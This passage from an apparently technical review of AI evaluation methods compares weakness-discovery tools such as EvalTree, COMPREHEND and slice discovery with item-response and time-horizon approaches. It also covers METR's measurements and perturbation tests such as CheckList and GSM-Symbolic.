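The user sets an accuracy threshold, and EvalTree applies a *binomial test* to each node. The test calculates how likely a model would be to get so few items right if its true accuracy on that skill equalled the threshold. If the probability is below 5%, the node counts as weak. With a threshold of 50%, a node with 20 items counts as weak only if the model got five or fewer right. For a node with 200 items, the cutoff is 87, because a larger sample can provide strong evidence of a smaller shortfall in accuracy.

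EvalTree reports a weak node only if all its children with at least 20 items are weak too. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that does badly on algebra overall and on abstract algebra, but well on basic arithmetic operations. Reporting "algebra" would hide where the weakness is, so the search continues down the tree, whereas Slice Finder's search would stop at algebra.

Unlike Slice Finder, EvalTree does not correct for the number of tests it runs. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% level applies to each node, not to the whole list, and leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold. A lower threshold makes the list stricter, but users still can't tell how many of the reported weaknesses are due to chance.

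#### Comparison with TextDiff and QualEval

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods that use a language model to list a system's weaknesses. One of them, TextDiff, shows the model 50 items the system got wrong and 50 it got right, and prompts it to suggest 20 possible weaknesses. TextDiff then scores the system on the items that involve each weakness and keeps the weaknesses with the lowest scores.

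QualEval reads all the items in batches, lists the skills they require and merges the lists until about 20 skills remain. A language model rates how relevant each skill is to each item, and an optimization program uses the ratings to assign each item to two skills. The skills on which the tested model scores lowest become the list of weaknesses. Unlike EvalTree, QualEval has only one level of detail. Zeng and colleagues had to write their own version of QualEval because the original code was not yet public.

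The EvalTree paper ran EvalTree and two other methods on one part of a test set, then measured the system's scores for the listed weaknesses on the rest. For MATH, it used 4,000 problems to find weaknesses and 1,000 to check them. It repeated the comparison on 10,000 real user requests from WildChat. On the new items in both test sets, the system scored lowest on the weaknesses EvalTree had listed, so EvalTree was better at finding skills the system really lacked.

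EvalTree was also cheaper. For a list of 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff's language model costs were about 20 times as high as EvalTree's, and QualEval's were about eight times as high. EvalTree's cost depends on the number of items, while the other two also cost more as the list of weaknesses grows.

#### Training on the weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the lists could guide training. For MATH, they used GPT-4o mini to write 128 problems with solutions, based on the nine weaknesses that EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Training on these problems raised Llama's accuracy on new MATH problems from 48.7% to 52.4%. This 3.7-point gain was 2.5 times the gain from training on 128 problems written from a general description of mathematical reasoning.

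On DS-1000, a set of data science programming tasks, the same method raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B from 29.2% to 36.9%. Problems based on EvalTree's list also raised accuracy more than problems based on equally long lists from TextDiff or QualEval. The EvalTree results are averages over five training runs, with standard errors of about 0.3 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain them.

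The gain depends on how the tree of skills is built, so a tester can't assume that any reasonable tree will work equally well. When Zeng and colleagues switched to a clustering method that always divides a group in two, the gain on DS-1000 fell from 7.7 points to 4.2, while the gain on MATH rose slightly, from 3.7 to 4.2.

#### A flaw in Chatbot Arena

An unexpected weakness can also point to a problem with the test. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 of the site's requests and ranked 64 models at every node. At a node about inclusive and ethical communication on sensitive subjects, two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

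An automatic moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the node's requests as toxic, compared with 4.72% across the whole site. Zeng and colleagues then looked at votes where the tool had flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic answer 50.9% of the time across the site and 86.8% of the time at this node. Stronger models often refused toxic requests and lost votes for it, so their low rank did not mean they communicated badly.

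The node figures probably come from few votes. The reported 86.84% matches 33 out of 38, and 97.37%, the share of votes in which the toxic answer won or tied, matches 37 out of 38. Even so, a preference this strong is unlikely to be chance.

### Newer methods

Later work has tried to make the descriptions more precise, use information from inside the model, and involve a person in the search.

#### COMPREHEND: more specific descriptions

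Descriptions in EvalTree can become too general to be useful, especially near the top of the tree. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) builds its tree from the bottom up to avoid this. A program pairs the most similar requests, and a language model writes the most specific request that both *entail*, meaning that it contains only what both ask for. The process repeats with these shared requests until one remains. For example, one user wants code for a small neural network and another wants a longer abstract for a paper on detecting intruders with neural networks. Their shared request is to write a detailed technical document on how neural networks are structured.

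Balakrishnan and colleagues compared COMPREHEND with EvalTree on 256 real user requests from WildBench. A language model scored each description against two random requests from the group below it and recorded the lower score. Requests supported 41.7% of the description's content with COMPREHEND, compared with 22.6% with EvalTree. Descriptions kept 39.1% of a request's important information with COMPREHEND, compared with 16.3% with EvalTree.

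COMPREHEND's descriptions are longer, at about 22 words against six, but length does not explain the whole improvement. When EvalTree produced descriptions of about 19 words, they kept more information, but their support fell to 17.6%.

Human ratings give these scores only limited support. People's average ratings were close to the language model's on most measures, but two people rating the same description barely agreed (correlations of 0.12 and 0.16).

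A second experiment tested whether the tree helps someone understand a model. A language model, standing in for a human analyst, used each tree to write a report on the strengths and weaknesses of Llama-2 7B, then used the report to predict Llama's scores on 64 requests. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.45 with COMPREHEND and 0.36 with EvalTree. For Gemma 7B, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.19. The reports summarized results on the same 64 requests, so the experiment measures how much information each tree preserves and doesn't test predictions for new requests.

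#### Concepts inside the model

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, group items by what happens inside a language model as it reads them. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. Another model gives each concept a label, such as "mathematical addition operator in calculations". An item counts towards a concept's score in proportion to how strongly it activates that concept:

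concept score = sum of (item result × activation) ÷ sum of activations

The researchers calculate this score for each test set and average it over the test sets that contain the concept. Because the concepts are the same for every test set, a user can compare results across very different tests. The method can also show what a collection of tests leaves out.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ten test sets. The model did best on concepts such as looping through sequences in code and expressing commitment to help, and worst on ones such as politely refusing inappropriate requests, cooking times and checking for palindromes. The test sets did not activate 314 concepts, including one about explaining why the assistant needs more information. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the items, the scores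 hardly changed (standard deviation 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Stable scores can still be misleading. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly only because it appears in the hardest items. They also count a concept as a gap when its score is close to zero, without requiring a minimum number of items, so a concept that appears in only one item counts as a gap if the model got that item wrong.

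A comparison with an earlier tool called AutoDetect shows how many gaps the concept method can produce. AutoDetect covers 116 categories of skill and found gaps for Llama in 43 of them. The concept method found gaps in 42 of those 43 and in all 73 of the other categories, for a total of 115 out of 116. Its agreement with AutoDetect is therefore weak confirmation, because any method that flags almost every category would agree on most of the 43.

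Bohacek and colleagues also ran EvalTree on MATH and found 71 weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while Zeng and colleagues used nine for training. The same method can therefore produce a short or very long list of weaknesses for the same model, depending on how the tester sets it up.

#### Asking a person to confirm

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that starts from a few known errors. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. A program might then pick out a second error, GPT-5's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person confirms that both errors belong to the same pattern, which may be that the model treats colder places as further north. The program learns from each reply and chooses the next item for the person to check.

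Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on labelled online comments, using the labels in place of a person's replies. The program had to learn which comments belonged to a given slice. On a slice called "disagree", based on readers' reactions, the best version classified 85.8% of comments correctly after receiving labels for 250 of the 12,504 available. Requesting labels for the comments whose classification was least certain worked better than choosing comments at random.

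Slices of comments that mentioned a particular group, such as women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. With a simpler classifier, the "disagree" and "sad" slices improved little with fewer than 1,000, probably because comments about women share words that a program can detect, while comments that make readers sad may have little in common. Because people had already defined the slices, the experiment shows that the method can fill out a known slice with limited labeling, but not that it can discover a new one.

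### Do discovered slices help people?

A discovered slice is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do, by having 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning study a model that detects objects in everyday photos.

For each type of object, such as trains or broccoli, a student first saw 40 random photos and the model's overall accuracy. The student then saw groups of 20 photos with the model's mistakes outlined in red. Some groups came from Domino and some from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method. The rest were a baseline of photos chosen at random from the model's mistakes. The students did not know which method had produced each group. For every group, they described where they thought the model did badly and marked the photos that matched their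 description.

Johnson and colleagues checked each description by collecting photos that fitted it and measuring the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the model's overall accuracy on that type of object. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions | Matching photos out of 20 |
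|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's lead over randomly chosen mistakes could be due to chance. About half of the beliefs students formed from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

Students could not identify a misleading slice by how well its photos matched their description. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods group photos by error as well as by similarity. Suppose a model does well on most photos of trains in snow but fails on a few. A method may group those few into a slice, and a student will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model does badly on trains in snow.

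People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30% of them, all three descriptions were different.

### Replies and the test with planted weaknesses

Supporters of automatic search can point out that Domino doubled the share of students' beliefs that were correct, even though the students couldn't test them. In practice, a tester can check a suspected weakness on new items before acting on it, as Johnson and colleagues recommend. The EvalTree study used held-out items for this purpose. Zeng and colleagues also found that weaknesses identified on MATH carried over to CollegeMath, a separate set of mathematics questions.

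EvalTree also avoids the problem that Johnson and colleagues suspect in Domino and PlaneSpot. It groups items by skill before using the model's results, so each node contains the successes on that skill as well as the failures. A node's score can still be low by chance, but EvalTree cannot create a weak group by gathering only the mistakes. It also generates a description of each node, so users do not have to guess what the items have in common.

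To test whether EvalTree finds the right weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues invented results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses in mathematics. The model had a 70% chance of solving a problem that involved none of them. In the most extreme version, each weakness involved cut that chance to a fifth, so it was 14% with one weakness and 2.8% with two. They then gave the results to all three methods and compared the ten weaknesses each method listed with the known ones.

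| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% | 75% |
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% | 64% |
| QualEval | 35% | 100% | 52% |

Precision is the average share of problems under each listed weakness that involved a planted weakness. Recall is the average share of problems under each planted weakness that the list covered. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

QualEval's descriptions were so broad that they covered nearly every affected problem, but most of the problems they covered were unaffected. For example, one planted weakness was solving equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. EvalTree named Vieta's formulas, while QualEval listed solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations. A developer who followed QualEval's list would spend most of their effort on skills the model already had. EvalTree also did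 best for most list lengths when the planted weaknesses were milder, and on the WildChat requests.

The test suits EvalTree in one respect, because every planted weakness was a skill that a language model could name. The same language model that named skills for EvalTree also decided which problems involved each planted weakness. EvalTree would have more trouble detecting that a model fails on vaguely worded requests. Its instructions tell the language model to leave out the details of each question, so vague and clear requests for the same skill would end up in the same node.

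## The case for measuring general ability and item difficulty instead

Labelling and automatic search both produce a list of slices on which a system scores badly. Some researchers doubt that such a list means much by itself, because a slice can be hard for every system. For example, the high-complexity Python functions were hard for both DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama.

Researchers who favor measuring general ability and item difficulty observe that systems that do well on one test usually do well on others. If so, one or a few numbers per system could capture most of the information in a long profile. A tester who knew those numbers and the difficulty of the items could predict most slice scores, and would only have to explain those that differed from the prediction.

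### A simple item response model

The statistical tool for this is item response theory. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it as a set of techniques for learning the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, from the record of who solved what. The simplest version uses one formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

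Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a system has a 50% chance of success on an item whose difficulty equals the system's ability. For a system with ability 1 and an item with difficulty −1, the gap is 2, exp(−2) is 0.135, and the chance of success is 1 ÷ 1.135, or 88%. The table gives the results for two systems.

| Item difficulty | System with ability 1 | System with ability 2 |
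|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 95% |
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% |

The less able system solves 88% of the easiest items and 27% of the hardest. Its profile would show a 61-point drop, but it has no special weakness, because a single ability produces all four of its scores.

A program estimates the abilities and difficulties by adjusting them until the predicted chances best fit the observed results. Items that only strong systems solve end up with a high difficulty. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between abilities and difficulties unchanged.

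### Weakness as a shortfall

With such a model, a tester can define a weakness as a slice where the system scores lower than the difficulty of the items predicts. The predicted score is the system's average chance of success over the items in the slice.

Suppose the system with an ability of 1 answers 100 multi-threading items with a difficulty of 2 and 100 loop items with a difficulty of −1. It gets 29 right on multi-threading and 75 on loops. The model predicted 27 for multi-threading, so the system did as well as expected there, despite the much lower score. On loops, it fell 13 short of the predicted 88. Chance would typically move that score by about three items, so the loops result deserves attention.

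The adjustment depends on whose results set the difficulty. If every system in the comparison is bad at multi-threading, the program assigns multi-threading items a high difficulty, and the adjusted profiles don't show the shared weakness. The code smells study avoided this problem by using human-written programs as its baseline.

A raw slice score also shows how often a system fails on a particular kind of task, which the adjusted score does not. A programmer who needs multi-threaded code will see this system fail about seven times in ten, and it doesn't matter to the programmer that other systems would fail as often. The adjusted score is more useful to a developer who wants to know where a system falls short of its own general level.

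### Do scores really rise and fall together?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the idea among these studies. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The goal was to compare models with no benchmark in common. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, the formula can place all three on one scale.

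Their version treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item and adds a slope:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's slope reflects how much its items vary in difficulty. If the slope is 1, a model whose ability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, because some of the items are easy enough for it. If the slope is 4, the items are nearly all equally hard and the same model scores 2%.

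A single ability value for each model accounted for most of the differences in scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation between models, and on those with more than 40, it explained 81%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to these same scores, so the figures measure how well one number summarizes known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

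The differences between a model's actual and predicted scores show its strengths and weaknesses after adjusting for difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

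With *factor analysis*, or the closely related principal components analysis, an analyst calculates how many underlying numbers are needed to reproduce most of the variation in a table of scores, rather than assuming a single ability. Greg Burnham did this in 2025 with nearly the same data, and Ho and colleagues describe the result. Two components explained most of the variation. One was roughly the general ability in Ho and colleagues' formula. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a mixture of strong coding with poor vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

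Both analyses support the claim that a few numbers capture most of the information. However, the models in Ho and colleagues' data come from several years of rapid progress. When newer models improve at everything, a single number separates them from older models very well, but it is much less useful for comparing models of the same generation. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a difference of at most five percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1. A user choosing among those ten may learn more from the second component than from the first.

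The number also depends on the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on every model's estimated ability. Factors also change with the choice of models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites two factor analyses of language models, done a few months apart, that found different factors.

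### METR's time horizon: human time as difficulty

Difficulty can be estimated without AI results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the time human experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

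A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. It gives the AI agent six independent runs at each task, and a program marks the results.
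3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. It reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is an item response formula in which the logarithm of human time serves as difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon serves as ability:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model. The model had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 4.9 hours and an 80% chance of completing tasks of about 49 minutes. Those two points imply a slope of about 0.54 log-odds per doubling of task length, so its chance of completing a 9.8-hour task would be about 37%.

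The horizon supports the idea of a general ability, because it agrees well with Ho and colleagues' ability estimates, which come from a quite different source. Those estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%.

#### The latest version

By spring 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55.1 hours), but METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

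METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a time horizon of about one working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

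The open-ended tasks are a problem for anyone relying on a single number. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A user who knew only that a model could complete a week's software work would not have expected either result.

METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. This is consistent with the finding that one number accounts for most differences between models. If all models are good at code and poor at judgement, a single ability score can rank them accurately even though all of them are far weaker at some kinds of work than you would expect from how long it takes humans.

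#### How well human time measures difficulty

The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

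A tester who judged slices using the plain logarithm of human time would expect a clear drop in scores between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks. If no drop appeared, the tester might credit the system with a special strength on the longer tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model gives every task its own difficulty. It starts from human time, then adds one shift shared by all tasks in the same family and another for the individual task. This model predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version did. The approach still uses labels, since someone had to sort the 228 tasks into 79 families first.

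The human times also contain errors. When METR (2026) enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the other 26 times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress would hardly change, because the error would affect old and new models alike.

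The new tasks also changed the estimates for models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. An ideal measure of ability would stay the same whichever items the tester used. METR attributes most of the movement to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs, and most of the new estimates were within the old, wide confidence intervals.

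### Eighteen kinds of demand

Zhou and colleagues propose a middle way between one general ability and a long list of topics. They rate each item on 18 scales, according to how much of each ability it demands, and then measure each model on the same scales:

- **Thinking and language (11 scales):** attention and scanning; understanding language; expressing ideas; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and does not know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; and spatial and physical reasoning.
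- **Knowledge (5 scales):** applied sciences, everyday life, formal sciences such as mathematics, natural sciences, and social sciences and humanities.
- **Other sources of difficulty (2 scales):** how unusual the item is, and its volume, meaning how long a competent person would need to read and complete it.

Ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved in her absence might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The volume scale measures how long the work is, separately from how hard it is. For example, ten simple sums marked as a single item are harder to get completely right than one sum, but they demand no more quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth value records how unlikely a guess is to succeed, such as 75% for a question with four options.

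GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on each of the 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check its work, five people rated a sample and agreed on common ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

#### From ratings to abilities

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Because items usually make several demands, Zhou and colleagues calculate success at each level using only items on which no other demand is higher. This reduces confounding, though an item can still make several demands at the same level.

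This left about 3,800 items for measuring Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural sciences. The model answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a tester repeated the 699 items at level 5 many times, the model's score would fall below 40%. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

They make the same criticism of ordinary slices. A model that scores 70% on logical reasoning tests and 50% on tests of another ability is not necessarily better at logical reasoning, because the second group of tests may be harder. Slices may also measure something other than what their names suggest. For example, a civil service examination intended to measure logical reasoning also made substantial demands on most of the other scales.

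The 15 models tested still had different profiles after this adjustment. Ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, gained most on logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds, although only about 300 items tested understanding of other minds.

#### Predicting individual answers

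Zhou and colleagues then trained a program for each model to predict from an item's 19 values whether the model would answer correctly. They evaluated each program by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen item the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does a prediction based only on the model's overall score, because it gives every item the same chance.

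The program that used the ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks not seen in training, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but did slightly worse on new tasks, at 0.79, and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the program took four seconds on a laptop chip.

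The fall to 0.75 matters most to users whose work differs from any published test. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to gaps in their collection, which had few very hard items and did not cover many combinations of demands. They also found that six of the scales predicted success nearly as well as all 19 values, which fits the claim that a few numbers contain most of the information.

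The study appeared in Nature in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published version, reports accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This may not be an improvement on the 2025 version, in which predictions for those two models had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, because "accuracy" in the summary may loosely mean AUROC. If it means the share of correct predictions, the relevant comparison is 71%, the score on the original items from always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed.

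Microsoft also reports that the same model can score above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on hard ones. Researchers who used different tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model can reason, even though their results are consistent with the same level of ability.

Other researchers have begun to use the ratings to make testing cheaper. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small subset of items to represent a larger test set.

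### The reply: equal averages, different successes

Supporters of profiles reply that two systems can have the same average and succeed on different items. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether code metrics predict failure, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. The two best open-source systems, OpenHands with the model Devstral Small and PatchPilot with Co-PatcheR, solved 234 and 230 of its 500 tasks. Both solved 175 of the same tasks, but OpenHands solved 59 that PatchPilot did not, and PatchPilot solved 55 that OpenHands did not.

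Mächtle and colleagues interpret this as specialization, but the overlap is also evidence for a shared scale of difficulty. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, we would expect both to solve about 108 of the same tasks (234 × 230 ÷ 500). Both solved 175, a little over halfway from 108 to the maximum possible overlap of 230.

Some of the 114 disagreements would also occur between two runs of a single system. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is one half when *p* is 50%. Two identical systems would produce 114 disagreements on average if they had a 50% chance of solving each of 228 tasks and always got the same result on the other 272.

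METR's repeated runs suggest that a large part of the gap could arise by chance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Suppose that a third of the SWE-bench tasks, about 167, were similarly uncertain for two identical systems. If the chance of success on each was 50%, two runs would disagree on about 83 tasks. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the runs would disagree on about 56. Random variation would then account for between half and three-quarters of the 114 disagreements.

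The true share could be lower or higher. GPT-5 is a different system, and METR's figures for it come from tasks near the limit of its ability, where results vary most. Mächtle and colleagues do not mention repeated runs, so we cannot tell specialization from luck using their count.

A tester could separate real differences between the systems from run-to-run variation by running each system several times on all 500 tasks. If two runs of the same system typically gave different results on 80 tasks, and runs of different systems did so on 114, the extra 34 would be evidence of a real difference. The tester would then have to find out what the tasks that favour each system have in common, because the pattern can help a user choose between the systems only if it extends to new tasks.

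## The case for changing one feature at a time

Tasks collected from the world differ in many ways at once, so the cause of a low score on one slice is often hard to identify. A Stack Overflow question about threads, for example, may be longer, vaguer and more recent than a textbook exercise on loops.

Some researchers therefore prefer to change one feature of an item, leave the rest alone and compare the results. A tester could rename the variables in a program like `first_negative` and ask the model again what it returns. If the model is reliably right about the original and reliably wrong about the renamed version, the renaming must have caused the errors. This method also needs fewer items than a comparison between slices, because comparing each item with its own altered version cancels out differences in difficulty between items.

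### Templates and small edits: CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this approach to language systems in *Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. A tester using CheckList first lists the abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation, and then writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple items with known answers. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces hundreds of them from short lists of words.
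- **Invariance tests** make an edit that should leave the answer unchanged, such as replacing one city with another.
- **Directional tests** make an edit that should move the answer in a known direction.

Invariance and directional tests don't need marked answers, so a tester can run them on any collection of real text. Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets sent to airlines to test three commercial systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The table gives the share of items each system failed.

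| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" must not count as negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Changing a place name must not change the result | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" must not make the result more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

RoBERTa, a research model, failed only 7.2% of the items in the first row, so the sentences were not too hard for every system of that time.

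The tests also revealed differences between models with almost the same average accuracy. BERT and RoBERTa were 91.1% and 91.3% accurate at recognizing duplicate questions. When one question asked about a person's life before becoming an agent and the other asked about life afterwards, BERT wrongly called every pair a duplicate, while RoBERTa made no mistakes. But the correct answer for every pair in that test is "not a duplicate", so a model biased towards that answer can pass without understanding "before" and "after". RoBERTa may have done so, since it failed every pair in a test where the questions did mean the same thing, such as how to become more optimistic and how to become less pessimistic. A tester needs both kinds of pair to distinguish understanding from a bias towards one answer.

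In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each template had conditions to keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them.

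For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the distribution of scores on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original problems had leaked into the models' training data, and that the models matched familiar patterns instead of reasoning. However, the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B barely dropped.

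They also reported that scores varied between the 50 sets. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gaps of this size are not surprising, because if a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses GSM-Symbolic as a case study in why evaluators need basic statistics. The count of 21 models out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, all the models' scores would drop together.

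#### Extra clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues then made the problems harder by adding clauses. One problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call:

| Version | Pricing rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause removed | $0.60 a minute | $36 |
| Standard | $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes | $31 |
| One clause added | $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two clauses added | 25% off bills over $10 | $18 |

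Each version keeps the rules in the rows above it. Scores fell more steeply as clauses were added. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this further evidence of pattern matching, since the number of steps rises only steadily. Their footnote weakens that inference, because an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step. A conditional discount may also simply be harder to work out than another price per minute.

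Adding a clause that didn't affect the answer caused the largest drops in scores. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65% on such problems, and o1-preview, then one of the strongest models, also did significantly worse. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause mostly didn't help, although a few weaker models improved.

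Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem is a less neutral change than replacing a name. Facts in school problems usually matter, so a reader might wonder whether Oliver threw the small kiwis away. The test measures whether a model can set aside the expectation that stated facts matter, which is useful to know but narrower than whether it can reason.

All these scores are for models from 2024 or earlier. People still cite them as if they described current systems, so the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested frontier models from 2026.

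### Puzzles that grow step by step

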